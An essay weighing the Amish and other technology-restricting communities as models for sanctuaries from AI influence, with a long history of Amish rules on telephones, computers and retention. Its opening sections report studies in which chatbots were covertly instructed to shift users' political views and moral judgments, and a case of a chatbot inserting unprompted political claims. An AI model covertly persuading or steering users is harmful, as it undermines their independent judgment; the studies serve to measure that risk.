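# Technology-restricting communities as models for sanctuaries from AI influence

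## What a sanctuary from AI influence would have to do

A sanctuary from AI influence is a place or community that stays apart from it so that the people there can form their own judgments. The idea is mostly hypothetical. The closest real examples are opt-out communities, groups that refuse or limit technologies their neighbours use. They include the Amish, Christian communities in North America who still travel by horse and buggy; Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, many of whom carry phones with limited functions; monasteries; and some communes. These groups set their limits for religious or social reasons, mostly long before chatbots existed. But they have a lot of practice at keeping a distinct way of thinking while living beside a much larger society, which AI may make harder for everyone.

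People increasingly talk to AI systems while making up their minds, including about what to value. The worry behind a sanctuary is that if a system is persuasive, the company that runs it, a campaign or government that uses it, or conceivably the system itself could influence what people conclude. This influence would be hard to notice, since someone who suspects it may well check with the same chatbot. In a crude case in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). People noticed, but they might not notice an operator who worked more gradually.

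AI has many opportunities to influence people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults report using AI daily. Some users also delegate moral judgments to it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user delegated value judgments or value-laden decisions to the assistant. Even the most common kind, false belief, was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases together seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. Users also rated these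 conversations more favorably than average, so consumer choice alone may not reduce the problem.

A sanctuary would protect moral reflection, which here means thinking, alone or with others, about what is right or worth wanting, with a real possibility of changing one's mind. It would guard against outside influence, meaning any idea, message or incentive from beyond the community that changes what members believe or want, whether it comes through machines or other people. But blocking all outside influence would hinder reflection, because it would also block good arguments from strangers, and people who never hear such arguments have fewer reasons to change their minds. A sanctuary would therefore have to select what it lets in, which is much harder than keeping everything out.

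### How much AI persuasion can do

How much people need a sanctuary depends on how strongly AI can influence them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, lasting a median of 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to change their view. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved participants' ratings 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

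The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and true and false claims worked about equally well. Participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to resist by being careful, and is a reason to consider protecting groups as well as individuals. The threat may be more limited when an argument reaches a community through a neighbour, because it then arrives at human speed.

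Most of the effect also wore off. When 2,782 of the participants rated the same stances again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Paid surveys guarantee that participants have a persuasive conversation, which might never happen in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues therefore built a working chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the first group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally over eight weeks. The second group used the ordinary chatbot and had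 a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. A control group had neither. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, those effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The effect was weak partly because the chatbot rarely raised the subject. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. In a typical session, mentions of it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Yet some users' habits gave the chatbot more openings, which led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations, and their views shifted no more than other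 users' did. Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the service as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

The tenfold gap may overstate how much weaker the hidden campaign was, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight after it ended, when such effects are largest. If it faded as much as the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues tracked, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after some months, which is not far from the hidden effect. This is a rough comparison across different countries and issues, and the hidden effect would presumably fade too.

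Neither experiment dealt with moral values, which would matter most to a sanctuary. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that did. In it, 53 young people in Hong Kong rated, on a 9-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had instructions to talk high ratings down and low ratings up. High ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they did not notice it was trying to sway them.

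This finding should not be given too much weight. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people answer the same question twice, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. Ratings of the comparison scenarios averaged close to the midpoint, so drift in the two directions would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule out drift as the explanation, but a larger trial would be more reassuring.

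Influence can also change what people do while leaving their opinions roughly the same. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged people to sign real petitions in conversations of about seven minutes. In the larger of two experiments, this raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A community could keep all its convictions while someone outside chose which ones its members acted on.

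None of this settles what stronger systems could do. If the advantage comes from making more claims per minute, it may have a ceiling, because a reader can take in only so much. But a more capable system might persuade people in another way, such as by waiting for the right moment in a person's life. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they note that training a model specifically to persuade can make it more effective.

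The effects of years of exposure are just as uncertain. Even if one exposure loses most of its effect within ten months, daily exposure could have a growing effect if repeated exposures add to one another. Weekly surveys during the eight-week experiment showed no clear sign of that. But *Tailored to you* found that participants felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves with each session, though it could not establish whether one change caused the other. No one in these samples had confided in the same system since childhood. On present evidence, a single conversation does not do enough lasting damage to justify withdrawing from society. The case for a sanctuary depends on what might happen with better systems and longer exposure, and there is very little data on that either way.

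### Why people point to the Amish

Writers often cite the Amish as a group that handles technology on its own terms. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, described his visits to them around 2009 in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*. He found a furniture workshop full of power tools running on compressed air, and farmers who were keen on genetically modified corn. He admired how a community lets a few enthusiasts try a new technology and then decides together whether to keep it. But he was unsure that this could work for anyone else, because he thought other people were good at trying things and bad at giving them up as a group. The writer Cal Newport later repeated Kelly's account with fewer doubts in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*.

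In his novel *Seveneves* (2015), Neal Stephenson uses the word "Amistics" for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to adopt. On his account, every culture makes such choices, often without being aware of it. Tom Chatfield introduced the word to philosophy readers in 2018 with *The art of Amistics* in New Philosopher, and Brian Boyd applied it to AI in 2024 with *Why We Need Amistics for AI* in The New Atlantis.

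Boyd complains that AI companies write their ethics for all of humanity while their critics argue over who should speak for it, and that neither helps a family or congregation. He wants communities with shared aims to make the decisions. His best argument is that parents find it much easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends do not have one. He admits that many decisions fall to bodies without shared aims, such as public school districts. This is a serious gap, because the Amish were already united by a church and did not come together to set a technology policy.

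Bill Gates took up the comparison in an interview with the podcast *Decoder*, which EconoTimes' *Gates Says AI Transition to Abundance Could Take About 20 Years* (2026) dates to 22 October 2026. Amanda Harding reported for The Daily Wire that he said, "A lot of humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier," and that one reason he gave was what people get from helping each other. According to TMZ's *Bill Gates Predicts Some People Will Reject A.I. for Amish Lifestyle* (2026), he imagined people who let AI do some jobs but still looked after their own children, cooked, made art and played sports, even if a machine could do these things better. Gates was talking about work and companionship, and someone could live as he describes and still ask a chatbot how to vote.

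### Refusing a tool and refusing an influence

A community can refuse AI tools without escaping AI's influence, and it can also refuse the influence while using the tools. People in a village without chatbots would still deal with doctors, customers, suppliers and relatives who use them every day and pass on what they have picked up. A dairy farmer who uses an AI system to watch for sick cows, on the other hand, is exposed to hardly any opinions through it. Boyd suggests that researchers build separate AIs for separate traditions, such as an Orthodox Jewish one. A community that adopted such a system would be accepting the chatbot and trying to refuse only the outside world's values.

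The Amish seem to judge a technology mostly by its effects. In The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, a writer who spent a total of three years in these communities calls the Amish "technology-agnostic", meaning that they care about what adopting a technology would do to the people around it. Kelly similarly reports that many Amish households gave up grid power because the wires tied them to the town and its concerns, yet some of the same people run diesel generators.

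A rule about machines can stand in for a rule about influence, and it is easier to enforce because neighbours can see a power line or a car. This may work less well for AI, since a chatbot can write a letter, a sermon or medical advice with no sign that it did. The purposes also differ, because the Amish limit technology to hold a community together. A rule that does this well might do nothing for independent thought, or might even hinder it.

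### Four questions for every case

An opt-out community could therefore meet all its own standards and still be a poor model for a sanctuary. Four questions help determine whether a community is a good model.

1. Does the community last? Pressure from AI could continue for generations, so a group that breaks up after a few years offers only brief shelter. Retention, the share of children raised in a community who stay as adult members, is the most useful figure here. It also matters whether the group depends on outsiders for income or for legal exemptions.

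2. Does it keep influence out? A list of banned devices does not answer this. The evidence has to be about what members hear, want and believe, and about the people through whom outside ideas reach them.

3. Can members reflect and change their minds? Control over schooling, reading and friendships may shut out a persuasive chatbot, and shut out doubt along with it. If leaders then tell members what to think, the community has only replaced one source of steering with another.

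4. Can they leave? Exit means leaving the community, together with what leaving costs in family, money and skills. Retention is hard to interpret without knowing those costs, because people who stay may agree with the community or may simply be unable to afford to go.

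## How Amish churches decide on a new tool

The Amish come from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who baptized adults instead of infants. They are named after Jakob Ammann, a convert who pressed for reforms in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. In the nineteenth century, the Amish in the United States divided further into progressives, who built meeting houses, and the Old Order Amish, who still worship in one another's homes. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the number of horse-and-buggy Amish in North America at 421,200, including children.

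No central body governs Amish churches. Each of the current 3,285 church districts is a congregation of 20 to 40 households that sets its own rules. A district usually has a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all men. Its rules, called the Ordnung, are mostly unwritten and cover clothing and conduct as well as machines. Diane Zimmerman Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, describes how people study the Ordnung before they join the church and promise to submit to it for life, knowing that the church can excommunicate and shun them if they break the promise. Everyone who votes on a tool has therefore already promised to abide by the result. Umble connects this submission to *Gelassenheit*, an early Anabaptist word for yielding to God, which in daily life means giving way to the congregation, one's elders and tradition.

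The rules vary a great deal among the many districts. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones were common years ago. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York, one of the strictest groups, will not speak into any telephone and ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. Both examples come from the historian Steven Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand*, which is also the fullest short account of how a district decides.

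### From the first user to a rule

A tool is not forbidden just because it is new. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, gave Quartz the example of a man who tires of his axe and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but he has broken no rule. If chainsaws spread, members discuss at the district's next council whether they want them at all. To some extent, they also discuss the man who started it.

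The council meets twice a year, before the communion service, to review the Ordnung. Members are supposed to come to communion in agreement, and a district that cannot agree may put the service off, which gives members a strong reason to settle disputes or avoid raising them. Much of the deliberation happens earlier and less formally, as members discuss what tradition has allowed, what neighbouring districts think, and what people need for their work. Lindsay Ems, the communication scholar who wrote the MIT Press Reader article, found that bishops, ministers and deacons hold many of these conversations themselves, partly to learn how members feel and partly to sway opinion. Once a consensus forms, the position is, in Umble's phrase, "grafted into the Ordnung".

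A bishop cannot decide for the church, but he controls the agenda. According to Nolt, he can delay formal approval of something new or ignore it while it spreads. The burden of proof is on anyone who wants change. Yet the formal review mostly reaffirms old customs, which leaves people fairly free to experiment where no custom exists. A district may confirm its ban on telephones in the home without specifying how far from the house a telephone must be. Some members then test the limit for months or years, until the church gets used to the practice or tells them to pull back.

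Churches respond to a new tool in roughly four ways. They may accept it, and Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) mentions gas grills and camping equipment among the things the Amish readily buy. They may limit it, as most groups do with electricity. These groups refuse the public power line but run fans, cash registers and copying machines on batteries. They may move it out of the home, as they did with the telephone, or forbid it, as they do with television.

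Amish churches give almost as much weight to where a tool will be used as to what it is. Most Amish schools have a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water, and no other technology. Homes have more, but the rules there are still strict because families raise children and the district holds its services in them. The rules are looser in barns and shops, and loosest on distant building sites. Nolt gives the example of a church that bars a woodworker from using power tools in his shop at home but lets a contractor use them to build houses for outsiders.

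Outsiders sometimes force a church to decide. In the 1960s and 1970s, American milk regulations began to require farmers to chill and stir their milk and to have it collected every day. Wetmore told Quartz that some Amish communities stopped selling milk and made cheese. Others wanted to keep their dairy farms and set up propane refrigeration. They would not work on Sunday, so they persuaded local wholesalers to collect early on Saturday and again that night.

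### What members object to

The Amish worry about cars mainly because of their effect on families. An Amish publication that Nolt cites concedes that using a car is hardly wrong in itself, but argues that using one freely sends family members off in all directions to lead separate lives. A related worry is that cars weaken ties between neighbours. When Wetmore asked an Amish man why his people did without cars, the man asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbours' names, and Wetmore admitted that he did not.

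Members also ask whether a technology would create a link through which companies and governments could weaken the community (Ems, 2014, *Amish Workarounds*). Television is the clearest example, because it brings other people's values into the home.

The Amish also object to things that encourage pride, even small ones. The university website Peaceful Societies, summarising Wetmore's research, reports that some districts forbid buttons as a sign of pride and that the Amish generally avoid being photographed because a portrait sets one person apart. Buggies, by contrast, are all about the same size and colour and travel at 10 or 12 miles an hour, so they give people little chance to show off. Some members also value limits. A bishop in Illinois told Nolt that a horse gets tired and then you have to stop, which doesn't happen with a tractor.

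The rule that puzzles outsiders most allows people to ride in cars but not own them. On Nolt's account, the churches' greatest fear about technology is that it makes individuals self-reliant. Someone who hires a driver gives up control, because they have to plan the trip and fit in with the driver. For the same reason, a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights while her own house has none. A business may also operate well outside the Ordnung if non-Amish partners hold 51 percent of it, because the Amish partner has given up control.

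The 51 percent rule seems to be partly a loophole, but relying on outsiders is inconvenient, and some members want that inconvenience. A businessman whom Ems calls Amos compared hiring outsiders to wearing Amish clothes, which make it harder for him to turn up in places where he should not be. As a model for a sanctuary, though, the arrangement limits use of the tool better than it limits outside influence. The business owners Ems interviewed used computers less by having non-Amish people build their websites, handle online banking and place their advertising, but this brought them into closer contact with outsiders.

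### The telephone

Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has the oldest Amish settlement in North America, and it had telephone service from 1879. Farmers got it in large numbers only after Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and competitors moved in. Umble counts fourteen companies that local promoters founded and developed there between 1898 and 1912. Some farmers strung their own lines from fence post to fence post, with four to six neighbours sharing a single "party line" on which anyone could listen in. The promoters were often neighbours too. Members of the more progressive Mennonite and Amish Mennonite churches helped organise several of the companies, and at least one Old Order Mennonite sat on a board. (The Old Order Mennonites are a separate church with Anabaptist roots and a similar way of life.)

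Some Amish families installed telephones before any rule forbade them. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account, one of the few written, of what went wrong. Two women were talking about a third over the line, and she heard them on her own receiver. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some members gave theirs up. Others refused, and in 1910 about a fifth of the membership left.

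The same writer admitted that the telephone was only one of the issues. The group that left said the split had more to do with its unwillingness to shun former members. Still, the departure seems to have shaped the rule. MAP Ministry, a Christian ministry to the Amish and so not a neutral source, says that before 1910 the Old Order had not fully agreed on new devices. The people who left took up telephones and electricity, and later cars. Those who stayed then wrote more cautions into their Ordnung, with fewer members left to object.

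The Old Order Mennonites in the same county had similar objections to the telephone but reached a different result. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones. In 1905 he ruled that members should not hold shares in telephone companies, but he let them keep their telephones. Two years later the eldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split, and Martin agreed to ban telephones for clergy but allow them for lay members. Mennonites in Ontario restricted telephones to businesses, while the groups in Ohio and Indiana suffered a major division. If careful study of how telephones affect a community had decided the matter, such similar churches would probably have adopted more similar rules. How much each leader feared a split appears to have mattered at least as much.

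A church could lose members who wanted looser rules as well as members who wanted stricter ones. In Kalona, Iowa, a conflict over telephones around 1912 led many families who wanted change to leave the Old Order church. In 1914, seven families who wanted stricter discipline also left for Buchanan County, where they founded what became one of the most conservative Amish groups.

After the ban, Lancaster's Amish still needed to reach doctors and customers, so families began to share telephones in small booths, or "shanties", at the ends of farm lanes. Over the following decades, according to Ems's summary of Umble's longer study, members came to regard the telephone as necessary for business and for reaching doctors, friends and relatives. Business owners moved their telephones nearer to their shops. LancasterHistory, a local archive, writes in a photograph caption that business demands "dictated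 a compromise", though the telephone still had to stay out of the house.

Voicemail made the compromise easier to live with. Nolt describes Amish shops advertising 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner would be standing by an outdoor telephone. At other times, callers reached an answering service. This let owners do business by telephone without interruptions to meals, which had been a large part of the objection to indoor telephones.

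Mobile phones entered Amish communities in the early 1990s through contractors who were building houses in places that did not yet have telephone lines. One man explained to Nolt that since landlines were acceptable in some circumstances, mobile phones "kind of became 'okay 2.0'". This reasoning from precedent might have worked if the phones had stayed the same. But the phones that churches had tolerated gained text messaging, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access, which most churches had already ruled out.

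Once mobile phones had spread among the Amish, they were hard for churches to take back. In 2007 Peaceful Societies reported that Amish bishops strongly disapproved of mobile phones but did not know who had them. Wetmore wrote in CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, "It's hard to follow the rules when you can't be caught breaking them." Ems interviewed five Amish business owners in northern Indiana in 2011 and 2012, and four of them had mobile phones. They described the phone as strictly a tool for work, and two said they used it only when travelling for work. But in one home she saw a phone charger on a car battery beside the couple's bed, a few feet from the baby's crib.

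In 2014 parents in the Lancaster settlement asked a businessman who had given up his mobile phone to speak to their teenagers. He granted that nothing on the internet was new to human beings, but it troubled him that the phone made choices private. He believed that people do not consistently choose well on their own and need help from others, who cannot help with a choice they cannot see. Nolt treats this as the central Amish objection. It would apply with little change to a private conversation with a chatbot.

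Some communities found a technical solution, which Ems describes in The MIT Press Reader. In one settlement, about 100 construction crews left for work every day and needed a way to call home. Ministers worried that private text messages could make affairs easier and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The result was the "black-box phone", an ordinary desk telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. The version for construction crews came in a plywood box and ran off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The phone cannot send texts or reach the internet, the crew shares it, and everybody nearby can hear the call. The ministers hoped it would make personal mobile phones unnecessary.

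Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had adopted a similar device, where people who owned mobile phones had got rid of them. This is impressive because Kevin Kelly doubted that anyone but the Amish could give something up as a group. Growing numbers of Amish now use the device daily, according to Amish America's *The Amish "Black Box" Phone*, but it has not settled the argument about smartphones.

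### Allen Hoover's computers

Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who repairs woodworking machinery near Ephrata, Pennsylvania, tried to do something similar for computers. Amish and Mennonite businesses needed to write invoices and keep accounts, and he feared that if they couldn't, their members would end up working in factories among outsiders. Since about 2004 he has sold them a computer with no internet connection, music or games. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, he estimated sales at 400 a year. ("Plain" is the usual word for the Amish and similar groups who dress simply.)

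The machine runs on Linux and includes a word processor, a spreadsheet, design software and an accounting system that Hoover's business developed. Every unit is identical, and owners cannot add programs. Hoover said he wanted this because his children would find uses for an ordinary home computer that he had no idea of. A church can judge a machine like this once and expect the judgment to hold, which it cannot do with a device whose functions change with new software.

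The computers spread before the churches responded, which does not fit the idea that churches examine a tool and then admit it. Hoover met a few times with business people to learn what they needed. "Probably made a mistake, we never asked the church for permission," he told the paper. Buyers lined up for the machine at a trade show for Plain businesses. Some churches later banned it for coming too close to the computer world, and Hoover says he understands why.

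More often, communities adopted the machine, grew dissatisfied because he would not add programs, and built their own versions. By his account, they eventually drifted into using the internet. He was describing competitors, so his account needs some caution, but Nolt had already found comparable steps by 2015. An Amish-owned company was building computers that could handle email but had no internet access, and businesses in some progressive areas had signed up for filtered internet service. Each step was small and had a business reason. A church that compares each new machine only with the last one could move far from its original limits without ever deciding to.

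### Rules that show who is Amish

The rules appear intended to prevent harm, but Wetmore (2007) argues in *Amish Technology* that they also set the Amish apart from their neighbours, whom they call "English". The Amish choose technologies that they think promote values such as humility and equality, but they also keep some because these make them visibly different. A horse and buggy slows its driver down and also shows everyone on the road which church the driver belongs to. Wetmore told Quartz that a community which accepts cars or television is no longer Amish, in effect treating the refusal as part of the definition.

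A dispute over refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s supports him. Most members of the settlement wanted kerosene refrigerators, but some church leaders objected. Dachang Cong, whose study Ems summarises, found that many churches eventually allowed them because they did not affect the features that distinguish the Amish, such as buggies, plain clothes, horses in the fields and worship at home. A refrigerator is less visible than these features because only guests see it. The decision kept most of the community together, but one conservative bishop lost his position over it, and a small group left to form a stricter church in southern Michigan.

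If Wetmore is right, some rules can work even when the reasons people give for them are weak. Whether buttons encourage pride may not matter much, as long as doing without them reminds people daily that they belong to a group with its own standards. This helps explain how rules that differ between districts can all seem to succeed. It also makes the Amish example harder to copy, since a secular group that picked its technologies purely on their merits would gain no such identity from them. A rule also marks membership only if others can see whether people follow it, and a member who secretly owns a smartphone still looks entirely Amish.

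### How much of this is careful evaluation

Admirers tend to describe the process as more orderly than this. Pauling and Phillips, whose book *Are We All Cyborgs Now?* recommends the Amish example to other Christians, describe a community that asks how each new device will affect the family, the home and the group. They cite Newport's account that the Amish start with what they value and work backward to the tool. They also cite Donald Kraybill, a leading sociologist of the Amish, who says that the Amish accept some modern things, reject others and bargain over the rest.

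Kraybill's word "bargain" fits the record better than Newport's sequence. The Amish do apply values to tools, and members can explain those values. A minister told Wetmore that the council tries to work out how a new idea will affect the church, adding, "If they affect us adversely, we are wary." But someone usually owns the tool by then, so the council settles disputes as they come up more than it tests tools in advance. Telephones came into Lancaster homes years before the ban, and mobile phones had a decade or more to spread before smartphones caused alarm.

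Waiting to adopt a tool lets the Amish learn from other people's experience with it. Wetmore says they use the rest of society as an experiment. Michigan Public (2013) spoke to an Amish deli owner who still did his accounts with pencil and paper and followed the advice to be neither the first nor the last in the neighbourhood to adopt something. Waiting works for tools whose effects are visible in other people's lives, as the car's were. It would work less well if the harm were a slow change in what people believe, which the neighbours themselves might not notice.

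Money strongly influences these decisions. In northern Indiana, the recreational vehicle industry and tourism have replaced farming as the main sources of income, so more members deal with outside customers. Amos and his five Amish co-owners found that their shop had been underpricing its goods and had lost $200,000. They quickly agreed to buy a computerised sales system with the internet disabled, although they were unsure that it was the right ethical or religious choice. Amos also told Ems that customers who cannot reach a business will go elsewhere. A church that refuses such tools may leave its members poorer or lead them to take factory jobs, and neither is good for a community that wants to stay together.

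David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion, describes an "Unspoken Deal" in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*. Ministers preach against mobile phones and the internet but do little to stop business owners from using them unless somebody forces them to act. In return, the owners limit their devices, keep them out of the way or leave them to non-Amish employees. Nobody votes on this arrangement, but it may be how much of the system works from day to day.

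In his review of Ems's book, Weaver-Zercher disagrees with her largely about what hidden use means. During her fieldwork, Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it. One minister, who used a smartphone and had a Facebook account, told her that how a person uses a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems reads such cases as members adapting tools to their values through conversation with family and church, and she calls the resulting protected space a "cultural sanctuary". Weaver-Zercher replies that this is a little like being told that his son respects his values because the boy breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking.

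Both readings could be true of different people. An owner who tells his minister about his phone and asks to be held to account still takes part in the group's judgment, while one who hides it avoids that judgment but stays in the church. Researchers who interview people willing to discuss their phones will tend to meet the first kind. In his review of Ems's *Virtually Amish*, Nolt (2023) suggests following the same communities over time to see how the controls function, which would be better evidence than either argument.

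Church splits also make the process look more harmonious than it is, because the people who disagree leave and those who remain can truthfully report a consensus. Elizabethtown College lists the wish to resolve church or leadership conflicts among the reasons the Amish start new settlements, of which there were 43 in the past year. A split can affect which tools people use generations later. In an essay published by Baylor University (2024), a Mennonite writer traces his use of a mobile phone, and his Amish third cousin's lack of one, to a Maryland congregation's split in 1895. Their great-grandmothers, who were sisters, joined different sides, so neither man weighed the telephone from scratch. Hoover expects another large split among the Lancaster Amish, this time over smartphones.

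The Amish achievement is real but smaller than the popular picture suggests. Districts have a regular occasion to ask what a tool is doing to them, a shared idea of what would count as harm, and enough authority to make people give something up. Their decisions then depend heavily on precedent, income and the risk of losing members. Ems warned in 2014 that Amish rule-making suits devices with a few functions and may need revision as technologies take on more varied tasks. A chatbot that can do the accounts and also discuss religion is an extreme case of that problem.

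### Who has a voice

Each baptized man and woman has an equal vote in the district, and Nolt mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive. But women cannot be ministers or bishops, so they have no formal part in setting the agenda. In the 1910 quarrel, for example, church leaders named women's gossip among their reasons for opposing the telephone and then made the ruling themselves.

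Business owners have more influence than their single vote gives them. They are usually the first to try a new tool, and by the time the district discusses it, they can say that jobs depend on it. Some are also ministers. A poorer member who thinks phones are damaging family life has no way to force a discussion except to complain.

People who have not joined the church cannot vote. Young people usually ask for baptism between 17 and 21. In some communities, teenagers own things that the Ordnung forbids their parents to have, on the understanding that they will give them up when they join. Their experience with phones might be useful to a council, but they can contribute it formally only after promising to submit to the church. Researchers have also heard less from them and from women than from male leaders. All five people interviewed for *Amish Workarounds* were male church leaders who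 owned businesses.

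## How the Amish keep their members and their legal exemptions

The Amish have lost members over telephones, refrigerators and shunning, but have still grown. They had 200 church districts in 1951, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, and have more than sixteen times as many now. Their population rose by about 10,245 in the year to June 2026. They do not seek converts, so nearly all of this growth comes from having large families and keeping most of their children in the church.

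### How family size and retention produce growth

In Yu's *Q&A* (2026), a Penn State interview, the demographer Cory Anderson says the average Amish woman has 6.1 children, compared with 1.5 for American women overall. About 85 percent of people born Amish remain Amish.

The birth figure is reliable because *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimated it in two separate ways and found just over six children per woman each time. The first estimate covers probable Amish households in a large government survey, identified mainly by their use at home of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect most Amish speak. The second is based on births listed in 71 directories that Amish communities print for their own use.

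A rough calculation shows how these numbers turn into growth. Take 100 Amish women. They will have about 610 children, of whom about 299 are girls. If 85 percent of the girls stay, the next generation will have 254 women, or 2.54 times as many. (This ignores the few who die young.) The birth rates in the directories imply that Amish mothers are about 30, on average, when their children are born, so the increase takes about 30 years. The doubling time is then:

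30 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.54 ≈ 22 years

The Amish population grew from about 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in 2026, a rate that would also double it in about 22 years. Elizabethtown College rounds this to 20. Growth over the past year was only 2.5 percent, which would double the population in 28 years, but a single year's estimate may not mean much.

Family size matters more than retention in maintaining the Amish population. At six children per woman, two-thirds of their children could leave and the population would still hold steady. With the American average of 1.5, it would shrink by more than a third in each generation even if 85 percent stayed. One small group, the New Order Amish Fellowship, is shrinking because its families have about five children and only about 32 percent of them stay. It is the most permissive Amish group.

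Converts add little to the Amish population. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched the directories for people who had joined from outside, and two knowledgeable converts helped fill the gaps. They found 154 in nearly a century, many of whom later left, according to Amish America's *Study*. The count omits people who came from closely related churches, but Anderson and Thiehoff expect that these were no more numerous.

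By contrast, every founding member of a sanctuary started today by adults worried about AI would be a convert. The community would need large families or a steady supply of recruits, and the Amish example offers little guidance on recruiting.

### Strict and permissive churches

Stricter Amish churches tend to keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011) cites figures that Charles Hurst and David McConnell published for Ohio in 2005. The Andy Weaver Amish, a conservative group that broke away in the 1950s over shunning, kept 97 percent. The Old Order kept 86 percent, and the New Order, which split off in the 1960s and generally allows more machines, kept 60 percent. Estimates for the Swartzentrubers, who are stricter than the Andy Weaver Amish, are near 90 percent, so retention does not always rise with strictness.

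The Tobe Amish, a New Order group, are permissive about technology but conservative about dress and worship, and they keep about 80 percent of their young people. This is a single small group, but it suggests that restrictions on technology may matter less for keeping members than the rest of the church's discipline.

Several other things could explain the pattern. Leaving is a bigger change for young people from strict churches. Hickey says they are less prepared for life outside, and their churches teach them that failing to join will lead to hell. In the Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill adds that conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places. More progressive families already live much like members of related churches that allow cars, so leaving changes less for them. Some of the New Order's losses are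 therefore people who changed churches and kept much of their faith, and a sanctuary might not count them as losses.

Sorting probably contributes to retention too. When a church splits, the strict side gets the members who cared most about strictness, and they raise the next generation. Members who want looser rules can also move to another Amish settlement and remain Amish. Both processes could work even if strict rules didn't make anyone more committed. Some theorists think strict rules do increase commitment, and the history of communes is a better test of that.

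The categories are also uncertain. Kraybill and two co-authors count more than forty Amish affiliations, while Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?*, argues for six and a handful of outliers. Petrovich points out that each district chooses which others to associate with, so the boundaries between affiliations are unclear. A retention rate for "the Old Order" averages over many churches with different rules. Many of the strictest churches also publish no directories, so their figures are the least certain.

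Strict churches have more children and keep more of them as members. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* reports Matthew Conrad's analysis of 37,000 households, in which the Swartzentrubers had the most children, followed by groups such as the Andy Weaver and New Order Amish. If both patterns hold, the strictest churches will make up a growing share of the Amish, unless they loosen their rules or split.

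### Leaving became rarer as farming declined

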